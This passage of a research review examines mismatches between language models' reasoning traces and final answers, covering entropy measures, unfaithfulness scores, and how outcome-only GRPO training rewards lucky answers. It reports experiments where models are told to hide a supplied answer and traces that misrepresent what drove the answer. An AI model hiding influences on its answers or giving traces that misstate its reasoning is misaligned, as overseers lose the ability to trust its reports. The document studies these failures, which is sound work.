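A split is also weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because causes can combine. A hint might raise the probability of option C from 2% to 30%, and resampled answers would then resemble those of an unsure model. In the study of Qwen3-32B under pressure from a user, resampling the letter would usually have restored the correct one, but the user's wrong suggestion may have raised the probability of the other letter.

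A small number of draws can also miss a split between answers. If the split is 70/30, four draws will all agree about 25% of the time, but ten will do so about 3% of the time. If the answer is a single letter that comes directly after the trace, the experimenter can read the split from the token probabilities without any sampling. When the model writes an explanation first, the experimenter has to sample many complete continuations.

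Measuring mismatch requires comparing individual answers, because average accuracy can stay the same when they change. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found that solutions to coding tasks regenerated from full traces were about as accurate as the originals. On question 1, regenerated answers would also be as accurate as the originals on average, but 42% of them would differ from the answer they replaced.

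Another difficulty is deciding where to stop the trace. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took traces on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, cut them at many points, and sampled 128 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer. In 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 14% from the 7B version, this chance stayed near zero until very late and then jumped. They attribute these jumps almost entirely to lucky guesses that the earlier reasoning doesn't support. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no late jumps.

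A guess of this kind is within-trace uncertainty if the model makes it after the trace. If the model writes the guess in the last line of the trace, every new answer sampled from that trace will probably copy it, and the trace will look decisive. If an experimenter cuts the trace just before that line, the new answers will vary. The same trace can therefore appear certain or uncertain, depending on whether its last line counts as reasoning or as an early answer.

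In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) fed traces back to models as part of experiments on shortening traces. Between a quarter and a half of the resulting accuracy came from copying answers that the traces had already restated. Deleting these restatements would better test whether the reasoning supports the answer. But it also changes the trace, so the new answers no longer measure the uncertainty that remained after the original trace.

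### Do faulty traces scatter?

Some methods judge a reasoning trace by how much the model's repeated answers vary. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained image-and-text models on multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace partway through, added slight noise to the image, and had the model continue several times. They gave the trace an extra reward if its continuations produced few different answers. The method assumes that a sound trace must lead to the correct option, while a faulty one may lead to the correct option or a wrong one.

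The assumption about sound traces has good support. The test used 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, all of which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had solved with correct reasoning. For each question, the final answer was removed and sampled four more times. The model gave an average of between 1.0 and 1.1 different answers per question. The test was not repeated with faulty traces.

Their calculation for faulty traces also assumes a particular kind of scatter. The correct option among $N$ has probability $p$, and the other options share the rest equally, so each of them has probability $q = (1-p)/(N-1)$. The average number of different answers in $M$ draws is then $N$ minus the number of options that one expects never to come up:

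$$N - (1-p)^M - (N-1)(1-q)^M.$$

With four options and four draws, a pure guess ($p = 0.25$) gives about 2.7 different answers. A trace that always leads to the correct option gives exactly 1. When $p = 0$, the formula gives 2.4 because it spreads the answers evenly over the three wrong options. But a trace that firmly supports one wrong option would give 1, the same as a sound trace. This does little harm in training, where a separate reward for accuracy still favors correct answers. It matters more when the count is used to detect doubtful answers, because it would not flag firm errors.

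Wrong answers tend to change when a model rewrites the end of its output, but they often stay the same. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* with five reasoning models on four sets of math and science problems. They kept the first 75% of each output and had the model write the rest again, using only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Depending on the model and the problem set, the model reached the same answer again 45% to 96% of the time when the original answer was correct, and 14% to 62% of the time when it was wrong. Correct answers were more stable than wrong ones in every combination of model and problem set.

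These figures still include some between-trace uncertainty, since the model rewrote a quarter of the text. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers recurred more often when more of the output was kept: 17.1% of the time with 25% kept, 28.6% with 50%, and 42.6% with 75%. The rate would presumably rise further if the model rewrote only the answer. Wang and colleagues' training results are consistent with this. In their main setup, performance peaked when they kept about 80% of each trace and fell when they kept more, which they attribute to too little room for different answers.

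*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast on arithmetic problems that a model had first answered wrongly. A second model from the same family tried to repair the solutions. It gave the original wrong answer 12.8% of the time when it saw only the question, and 74.3% of the time when it also saw the full faulty trace. Some of the increase may be copying, since the trace contained the wrong result. Still, the pattern is close to question 2, where the error is unstable across fresh traces but stable once a particular trace exists.

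Faulty traces can also lead reliably to the right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied artificial grade-school math problems in which every step can be checked. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. On the longest problems, 119 of the invalid traces contained a wrong value that a later step happened to multiply by zero. An error like this need not make the answer vary.

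### Certain and mistaken

The entropy formulas don't take the correct answer into account. They measure how firmly a model favors one answer over others, whereas a user generally wants to know the chance that the answer is wrong. These can differ completely, because a model can firmly favor a wrong answer. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues define confidence as the probability that an answer is correct given the question, the trace and the answer.

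Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, give an example from a model that takes images as well as text. The correct answer was 2 inches, but as the trace moved toward 3, the model's probability for "3" rose sharply, to above its level when the model answered without reasoning. Across several open-weight models, Welch and colleagues found that reasoning often improved accuracy but made answer probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They explain that once a trace has in effect chosen an answer, the probability of the answer's tokens mainly reflects agreement with the trace. Low within-trace uncertainty, and hence a low chance of mismatch, is then a sign that the model has settled on an answer, whether or not it is correct.

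*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple model of how this could happen. A language model picks a hypothesis at the start, and each later token tends to support it, so stated confidence grows as the reasoning gets longer but the chance of being right doesn't change. The argument assumes that the language model never revises its first hypothesis, which is too strong an assumption for traces that backtrack. Welch and colleagues also found that longer traces had lower confidence on average, although this may be because harder questions produce longer traces.

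Adding the between-trace part doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five sampled solutions all reach the same wrong answer, 20, so the entropy estimated from those answers is zero.

Even a mismatch that comes from uncertainty may accompany a correct answer rather than an error. On question 1, the model concludes A in every trace but answers B in 30% of runs. If A is correct, the mismatches are exactly the errors, and a detector that gives them low confidence has an AUROC of 1. The same detector scores 0 if B is correct, because the mismatches are then exactly the right answers. The model's uncertainty is the same in both cases, so whether mismatch predicts error depends on how often the trace conclusion is right.

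## Measured links between unfaithful answers and answer entropy

Few experiments measure unfaithfulness and uncertainty on the same answers. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured both in four open-weight models, scoring how much each answer depends on parts of the trace that don't support it. In every combination of model and question set they tried, answers with higher scores tended to have higher entropy. But a high score doesn't require the trace and the answer to disagree, and much of the correlation may come from the formulas for the two quantities, so this may be only weak evidence that unfaithful answers are uncertain.

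### Scoring an answer

A trace often contains steps that the answer doesn't need, such as an abandoned attempt or a side calculation. To find the steps it does need, Liu and colleagues gave each trace to another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each step and for the final answer, DeepSeek listed a smallest set of earlier steps whose results are enough to derive it. These lists form a graph, with an arrow from each listed step to the step or answer it supports. In one example, a model substitutes a different number into an equation in each of its first four steps, but the solution uses only two of the results, so the other two steps have no path to the answer.

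The next stage compares the model's predictions of the answer in three contexts: the question $x$ with the whole trace $r$, the question with only the supporting steps $s$, and the question alone. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ is from another set $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical. Summing over the answer's tokens, with $a_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$, gives two quantities:

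$$D_{1,Y} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, r, a_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s, a_{<t})\bigr)$$

$$D_{2,Y} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, s, a_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\bigr)$$

$D_{1,Y}$ is the effect of the remaining steps on a model that already has the supporting ones. $D_{2,Y}$ is the effect of the supporting steps on a model that has only the question. Answer unfaithfulness is the share of the total that comes from outside the support:

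$$\mathrm{Unfaith}_Y = \frac{D_{1,Y}}{D_{1,Y} + D_{2,Y}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 from the question alone, 0.6 with the supporting steps, and 0.9 with the whole trace. Then $D_{1,Y}$ is about 0.23, $D_{2,Y}$ is about 0.02, and the score is 0.92. The score can be this high even when the whole trace argues for "yes" and the final answer is "yes", with no mismatch between them.

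The method has no natural way to represent an open contradiction, because it assumes that some chain of steps leads to the model's answer. If a trace establishes B and the answer is C, no steps support C, so the graph must either show the answer as unsupported or include a connection that isn't in the trace.

The experiments also differ from ordinary use of reasoning models. Liu and colleagues prompted instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Ministral and Llama to write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. They had the models answer at temperature 0, which rules out mismatches caused by sampling unlikely tokens. They produced the shorter contexts by deleting steps, so some of $D_{1,Y}$ may reflect how the model responds to text with gaps.

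Using DeepSeek rather than another model to build the graphs seems to matter little. When GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash built graphs from the same Qwen3-30B traces, most of the arrows matched DeepSeek's (F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.93). The average answer score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 0.0282 with DeepSeek's graphs, 0.0267 with GPT's and 0.0274 with Gemini's.

### Secretly supplying the answer

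To check that the score detects hidden influences, Liu and colleagues had a model attempt each question again with its earlier answer in the prompt, attributed to an expert, and told it not to mention that answer. For Qwen3-30B, average answer unfaithfulness rose from 0.0314 to 0.0501 on MATH, from 0.0293 to 0.0621 on the harder set Omni-MATH-2, and from 0.0545 to 0.0773 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The score for the whole trace, which adds up the same quantities over all the steps, did not rise. It did rise on all three sets when the hidden material was an outline of the solution.

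The effect was weaker for Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a hidden answer raised the score only from 13.92 to 14.99, with a standard error of 0.43 on each figure. The score rose more, from 14.84 to 32.56, when this model was told that its original answer was wrong and then changed it.

It is less clear why the hidden answer raises the score. Liu and colleagues add it to the question, and all three contexts include the question. If they scored the second attempts with this extended question, as their definitions imply, $D_{1,Y}$ can't measure reliance on the hidden answer, because the model has it with or without the extra steps. But $D_{2,Y}$ should fall sharply, since the model no longer needs any steps to predict the answer. A smaller $D_{2,Y}$ raises the ratio even if $D_{1,Y}$ stays the same.

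One of their examples shows how large this effect could be. Qwen3-30B finds the area of a circle in four steps, the last of which gives the result, 25π. At first $D_{1,Y}$ is about 0.000001 and $D_{2,Y}$ is 4.17, so unfaithfulness, the ratio of the first to the second, is practically zero. When the answer is hidden in the prompt, the steps, the graph and the final answer are essentially the same, but unfaithfulness is 0.125. If $D_{2,Y}$ stayed the same, $D_{1,Y}$ would have to be about 500,000 times larger to produce that score. A large drop in $D_{2,Y}$ seems more likely, although the results for this condition include only the ratio.

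This example also seems to conflict with a link between unfaithfulness and uncertainty, because an expert's endorsement should make the model more certain of its answer, yet the unfaithfulness score goes up. Measuring answer entropy in the hidden-answer condition would show whether unfaithfulness can rise while uncertainty falls.

### Correlations with entropy and errors

The main results are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Liu and colleagues averaged entropy over the answer's tokens, given the full trace, so their measure includes uncertainty within a trace but not between traces. The last column of the table shows their figures for correctness converted to AUROC, treating high unfaithfulness as a sign of error.

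| Model | Question set | $\mathrm{Unfaith}_Y$ and entropy | $D_{1,Y}$ and entropy | $D_{2,Y}$ and entropy | AUROC of $\mathrm{Unfaith}_Y$ for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | MATH | 0.644 | 0.801 | 0.181 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B | Omni-MATH-2 | 0.796 | 0.883 | 0.033 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.595 | 0.856 | 0.422 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 0.585 | 0.661 | 0.063 | 0.60 |
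| Qwen3-4B | Omni-MATH-2 | 0.733 | 0.807 | −0.030 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.426 | 0.842 | 0.416 | 0.53 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MATH | 0.384 | 0.596 | 0.165 | 0.58 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.330 | 0.631 | 0.387 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.064 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.347 | 0.483 | 0.261 | 0.49 |

Answer unfaithfulness correlates positively with answer entropy in all ten rows, from 0.330 to 0.796. $D_{1,Y}$ alone correlates more strongly in every row, from 0.483 to 0.883, so dividing by the total weakens the relationship. The whole-trace score correlates only weakly with answer entropy, from 0.04 to 0.24.

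The link between unfaithfulness and errors is weak and changes direction across datasets. For Qwen3-30B, unfaithfulness was slightly higher among correct answers on both mathematics sets, but higher among wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Surprisingly, $D_{2,Y}$, which counts as faithful dependence, identified errors better than unfaithfulness did in eight of the ten rows, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3-30B on MATH. Difficulty might explain this. A model can often guess the answer to an easy question without any steps, which keeps $D_{2,Y}$ small, but its answer to a hard question depends more on the steps. Since $D_{2,Y}$ is in the denominator of the unfaithfulness score, the score would then tend to be lower on hard questions, where errors are most common.

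### A shared floor

Entropy and $D_{1,Y}$ both come from the model's answer probabilities given the full trace, and both are close to zero when the supporting steps settle the answer. This is common because the last step of a mathematical solution usually states the result. In the circle example, the fourth step alone makes 25π nearly certain, so entropy is low. The other three steps can't add much, so $D_{1,Y}$ is tiny too.

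Two possible answers are enough to show the problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of the less likely answer given the full trace, and suppose that deleting the unsupportive steps multiplies it by $k$. When both $\varepsilon$ and $k\varepsilon$ are small,

$$D_{1,Y} \approx \varepsilon\,(k - 1 - \ln k), \qquad H \approx \varepsilon\,\Bigl(1 + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Bigr),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in natural units. Both quantities shrink roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If deleting the steps doubles the chance of the other answer, $D_{1,Y}$ is about 0.037 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and about 0.0003 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The steps have the same relative effect in both cases, but the first answer looks about 120 times more dependent on them. Its entropy is also about 40 times higher.

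A correlation can therefore appear even if uncertain answers don't rely on unsupportive steps any more than certain ones do. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in ten to one in a million, and the term in $k$ is unrelated to $\varepsilon$ and typically varies by a factor of ten in either direction. The Spearman correlation between $D_{1,Y}$ and entropy would then be about 0.8. These ranges are illustrative, but they show that the shared floor could produce correlations as large as the reported ones. Using ranks makes this worse, because the gap from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand counts as much as the gap from 10% to 40% if the same number of answers fall within each.

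Dividing $D_{1,Y}$ by the total doesn't remove the floor. In the circle example, $D_{2,Y}$ is large because the model can't easily guess the area from the question, so the ratio is as close to zero as $D_{1,Y}$ is.

The results for intermediate steps fit this explanation but don't prove it. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, the correlation between a step's unfaithfulness and its entropy falls from 0.585 at the answer to 0.242 one step back and 0.044 two steps back. For some models it becomes clearly negative further back. Few intermediate steps repeat something an earlier step has already settled, so the floor should matter less for them. But early steps distort the correlation in a different way, because a second step that builds on the first has no other steps to depend on, so its $D_1$ is exactly zero however uncertain its wording is.

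The simplest way to find out how much of the correlation is real is to measure the deleted steps' effect as a change in the log-odds of the answer, which doesn't automatically shrink as the answer becomes certain. Another is to discard answers that the supporting steps already make, say, 99% certain, and see whether the correlation remains among the rest.

A control experiment could paraphrase the unsupportive steps or delete filler, instead of deleting the unsupportive steps, and calculate the same divergence. If the result correlates with entropy just as strongly, uncertain answers are simply more sensitive to any change in the text. Liu and colleagues have some similar data from scoring the same steps in different orders without changing the graph. The original order had a slightly higher answer score than the average alternative, so the score depends partly on the order of the steps as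 well as on which ones support the answer.

It would also help to measure entropy from a separate source, such as the spread of final answers over many fresh traces, so that it doesn't come from the same probabilities as $D_{1,Y}$. This would measure total uncertainty instead of within-trace uncertainty. The model's belief about the answer before it starts reasoning needs a separate control. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) identifies this initial belief as a strong confounding factor that affects both the trace and the relationship between the trace and the answer. A model with no clear initial belief might write a less orderly trace and also end with an uncertain answer, without either causing the other.

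Fine-tuning could test this link more directly. Liu and colleagues trained models to rely more on supporting steps, but for Qwen3-30B on MATH, whole-trace unfaithfulness was only slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning (0.1890 versus 0.1935). They checked accuracy afterward, but not whether answer entropy also fell.

### Unfaithfulness on close calls

Even if the correlation is partly an artifact, unfaithful answers might still be most common on questions the model can barely decide. Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions are a good test of this, because their method doesn't involve answer probabilities. They asked 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, ten times each. In 0.04% to 13.49% of pairs, depending on the model, the answers leaned so strongly toward Yes or toward No that the two versions contradicted each other.

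The questions about the Ajay River and the Argentine salt flat are one such pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always got one version right, and its answers to that version have an entropy of 0.08 bits. It got the other version wrong in 63% of runs, which is close to an even split and gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. This uncertainty was at least partly between traces, since some runs compared latitudes and others rejected the comparison.

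Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered Yes in 25 of 25 runs when asked whether *Taal* came out after *Puratchikkaaran*, and Yes in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. The entropies are 0 and 0.40 bits, which would normally suggest confidence, but the model didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked for the date, it gave years from 1987 to 2013 with thinking mode on, and replied that it had no specific information with thinking off. Its Yes/No answers were consistent because it leaned toward Yes. About a third of the traces acknowledged some doubt about the dates, but none of the final responses did.

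A model can therefore have low answer entropy even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and unfaithfulness may be more closely related to missing knowledge than to entropy. Another comparison also suggests this. With a small thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to choose at least once on 27.1% of all questions. Among the pairs that it answered unfaithfully with a much larger budget, about 80% included at least one of these questions. Because each pair contains two questions, the corresponding figure for all pairs could be anywhere from 27% to 54%. The 80% is still higher, but it comes from only about ten unfaithful pairs.

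When Arcuschin and colleagues allowed models to answer "N/A", the share of unfaithful pairs fell by about half for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 2.17% to 1.03%), but it hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini (from 13.49% to 12.81%) and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that unfaithful answers are not only forced guesses, since the option to abstain should then have removed most of them. GPT-4o-mini's rate also stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, which suggests a stable preference rather than random variation in sampling.

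The study's design limits what these data can show about close calls. Arcuschin and colleagues chose obscure subjects and fairly similar values, so there are few easy questions for comparison. They also count a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differs by at least 50 percentage points. This threshold excludes the most undecided cases, because a model that guessed at random on both versions would be right about half the time on each.

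One pattern in these data, "answer flipping", comes close to a mismatch. The model reasons the same way about both versions of a question but fails to reverse its final Yes or No. Gemini 1.5 Pro reportedly did this when comparing the latitudes of two places in Syria, answering one version wrongly in 7 of 10 runs after correct reasoning. Such a split would suggest real uncertainty about the answer, but the evidence is thin. In the response printed as an example, the answer matches the reasoning, since the model places Qabu Shamsiyah to the north and answers No when asked whether it lies to the south.

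Unfaithful answers can also come with steady confidence. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) gave models prompts with a cue suggesting an answer, then tracked that answer's probability as they reasoned. In small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, traces that never mentioned the cue still moved the model toward the suggested answer, so a trace can influence the answer without being faithful. In the reasoning models, confidence in that answer was typically high from the start and changed little.

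### Opposite answers from similar traces

Close calls also arise when a document conflicts with a model's own knowledge. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, along with a document containing a wrong answer. In one condition, the user presented the document after the model had answered. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The models wrote their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

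In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one of these conditions and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the traces using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Pairs of traces with opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for pairs on unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer, comet discoverer and guitar teacher both times, but agreed only once with a document calling him a politician.

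Traces can be similar and still faithful when the answers differ. The prompts gave the document different weight, so a model could reasonably recall the same facts and reach a different decision. Embeddings also mainly reflect subject matter, and a single "not" can reverse a conclusion without changing the similarity much. GPT-4o was an exception, with traces that differed noticeably more when its answers did. They contained specific facts in one condition and admissions of ignorance in the other.

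The confidence ratings contained some information that the arguments didn't. On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had answered correctly before seeing any document, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. The ratings were more closely related to the model's final decision, averaging 2.98 when it followed the document, 4.42 when it kept to the correct answer, and 3.70 when it hedged or gave another answer. Since the model gave the rating after its reasoning and just before its answer, the rating may partly reflect a decision the model had already made while reasoning.

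If answers changed mostly on close calls, confidence should be lower in the pairs where the answer changed. It was slightly lower (3.28 against 3.52), but the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.074$). Across all conditions, Claude's confidence ratings were almost unrelated to its decisions, but on obscure questions in the two conditions described above the correlation was −0.587, meaning that it followed the document more often when its confidence was low. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the ratings partly reflect the instructions rather than what the model knows. Part of the discrepancy may come from a further condition in which models were told to use only the document, so a high rating expressed confidence in the document.

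These ratings exist only because the prompt asked for them. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that without such a request, models often word their answers decisively even when they are very uncertain, so ordinary output may not contain the same signal.

The document experiment produced almost no open mismatches. Among 2,263 answers that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one, from Gemini, whose trace had concluded that the document was wrong. The models' confidence varied widely over these questions, and their answers changed in about a fifth of the comparisons between the two conditions. When an answer changed, the trace's conclusion nearly always changed with it.

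## Mismatches caused by training

Mismatches become more common when developers train a model only on whether its final answers are right. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models that answer questions about images, and the size of the increase varies a lot between studies. This kind of training can make a model strongly favor an answer that its reasoning doesn't support, so a mismatch may not be a sign that the model is uncertain.

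### How a lucky answer earns full reward

Most of these studies use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of outputs, each with its own trace and answer. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, output $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar R$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

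$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}.$$

If this advantage is positive, training makes every token in the output more likely. If it is negative, training makes every token less likely.

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is C, and three of eight outputs give C. Those three each get an advantage of about 1.3, and the other five each get about −0.8. If one of the three argues for B and then gives C, it gets the same 1.3 as the two with sound traces. Training then reinforces both the bad trace and giving C after a trace that points to B. Training likewise makes a sound trace for C less likely if the output ends in B.

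In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two responses was better. The model would conclude in its reasoning that response 2 was better, then answer 1. They explain that rewarding such outputs teaches the model that its reasoning and answer need not be linked. They describe the mismatches as frequent but give no rate.

A mismatch of this kind could reflect uncertainty early in training but not later. Lin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both sampled outputs at temperature 1 during training, where a model that is undecided after its trace often produces a mismatch by chance. Rewards reinforce the mismatched answers that are correct. After many rounds, the model might give the same mismatched answer nearly every time, with almost no uncertainty left. Sampling new answers from the same traces at several points in training would show whether this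 happens.

Training favors mismatches only where the model can do better without the trace, for instance because it recognizes the question or can read the answer directly from the image. If the trace's conclusion is usually right, following it earns more reward than departing from it.

### Mismatch rates during training

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) report the steepest rise in mismatches on image questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and tested it on 500 questions from each of five sets. The mismatch rate, as measured by a judge model, rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140.

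Accuracy rose from 49.0% before training to 53.6% at the end. Right answers with a mismatched trace rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of all outputs, an increase almost as large as the gain in accuracy. Right answers with a matching trace made up 47.3% of outputs before training, peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, and fell back to 47.4% by the end. So training improved the answers throughout, but it improved the traces only early on.

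The judge made some errors. When the options appeared only in the image, it couldn't match the shape described in the trace to the letter given as the final answer, even though both referred to the same option. Such errors were also possible before training, so they can't easily explain a threefold rise unless training also made the model give bare letters more often.

Huang and colleagues found a smaller change. They applied GRPO to a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained on worked examples, and used GPT-4o-mini to measure consistency between trace and answer. Consistency fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a set of questions about videos. Human experts who checked 50 outputs from each set also found a fall, but of only three outputs on MathVista and two on MMVU. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points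 on mathematics and 0.4 on video, although accuracy on MMVU fell from 61.3% to 60.8%.

Their results with shuffled answer options moved in the opposite direction. With the trace held fixed, the trained model gave the same answer before and after shuffling on 49.8% of MMVU questions, up from 31.4%. The increase could mean that the answer depends more on the content of the trace, or that the model ignores the trace more often and answers from the video, so this test can't show whether the trace and answer have become mismatched.

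Cao and colleagues collected about 719,000 outputs from four Qwen models at early, middle and late stages of training, and had GPT-5 judge them. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were rarer on visual perception than on mathematics and puzzles. On test questions, the rates after standard training ranged from 8% to 100%, with the highest from a model with 2 billion parameters on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Cao and colleagues also count traces that reach no conclusion as mismatches, and they suggest that small models often write empty traces, so the 100% doesn't mean that every answer contradicted its trace. Because the study compares stages of training, it is better evidence that training fails to remove mismatches than that training creates them.

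If training rewards answers that depart from bad traces, mismatched answers should be right more often than the traces' conclusions, as Cao and colleagues found. But Huang and colleagues report the reverse for Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a right answer. Rewards for lucky answers can't explain the larger group, since its answers are wrong and training gives such outputs a negative advantage. Some of these mismatches may come from the model matching its conclusion to the wrong option letter.

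### Multiple choice and open answers

Lucky answers are easy to get on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses in all eight outputs has a 90% chance of being right at least once, and that output gets a positive advantage whatever its trace contains. If the answer can be any number, guesses almost never succeed, so all eight outputs get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

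*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a task with only two possible answers to open-answer mathematics. In the two-answer task, models wrote a critique of two responses and then chose the better one. When they chose correctly, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for such judgments. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The comparison shows that a two-way choice rewards bad reasoning much more often than an open-answer problem does. A flawed critique isn't necessarily a mismatch, however, because it can still support the choice that follows.

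Guessing can't be the whole explanation, however. On the legal exam questions that Lin and colleagues used, any combination of the four options may be right, and only the exact combination earns a reward, so a blind guess among the 16 combinations would succeed about 6% of the time. Their medical questions have one right answer among five options, so a guess would succeed 20% of the time. Yet after standard training, the mismatch rate was higher on the legal questions (31%) than on the medical ones (19%). Questions with several right options may produce more mismatches because the trace and the answer have to agree on every option.

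Jia and colleagues' results also show that using open-answer questions only partly prevents mismatches. Before training, their model had a mismatch on 5.9% of multiple-choice questions and 1.8% of open-answer questions. After outcome-only training, the rates were 20.4% and 14.7%. On multiple-choice questions, the model typically reached one answer in its trace and then gave another letter or the nearest available option. On open-answer questions, it more often derived one result and then gave a different number without a new derivation.

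The training material seems to matter more. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems with open answers, its mismatch rate on the image questions fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. During this training, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of the 500 outputs inspected at each checkpoint, compared with 6.2% to 10.8% during training on image questions. The two sets also differ in subject and in the use of images, and Jia and colleagues don't treat the comparison as isolating any one cause. The mismatch rate also varies between runs. Training on image questions ended with a rate of 8.2% in this comparison and 19% in the main experiment.

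A list of options can cause mismatches even without such training. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* tested models from 2024 and earlier on 300 arithmetic problems. In one version, none of the listed numbers was correct, so the right choice was "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of these problems but chose the right option on only 16.7%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.7% and 97.7%.

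The options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal a mistake. If a trace arrives at 3.4 and the options include 3.5 but not 3.4, the missing value is evidence of an error in the calculation. A model that then chooses 3.5 has a good reason to depart from its trace, and the mismatch does indicate doubt about the trace.

### Three types of mismatch in legal questions

Lin and colleagues looked more closely at what the mismatches consist of. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the legal questions, and its accuracy doubled from 29.3% to 58.5% while the mismatch rate rose from about 7% to 31%. Their judge was DeepSeek-V3. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.61 with those of one human who checked 100 outputs in each subject, so individual labels are unreliable. They sorted the mismatches into three types, shown here with invented examples:

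| Type | Options the trace accepts | Final answer | Change during standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | None | B | Slight rise |
| Over-selection | A and B | A | Large rise |
| Dissociated answer | A | D | Large rise |

They conclude that the model becomes less likely to rule out wrong options. They also suggest that standard training makes the model "more hesitant when facing difficult questions", since mismatches are more common among wrong answers.

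Over-selection is the mismatch most plausibly explained by uncertainty. If a trace accepts both A and B but the answer gives only one, the model may be unsure which to keep. But training could produce the same pattern without any uncertainty. Only the exact combination of options earns a reward, so a model might learn how many options are usually right and shorten its answer to match that number.

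Dissociated answers are harder to describe as hesitation, because the model settles on one option in its trace and then gives another. In the burned equipment example, the switch to A and C already happens in the trace's last line, so the final answer is probably mostly decided before the model writes it.

The evidence about difficulty is also indirect, because the model may be confident and wrong. Resampling the final answer from the same trace would be a better test, since an uncertain model should sometimes answer A, sometimes B and sometimes both.

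### Rewards for consistency

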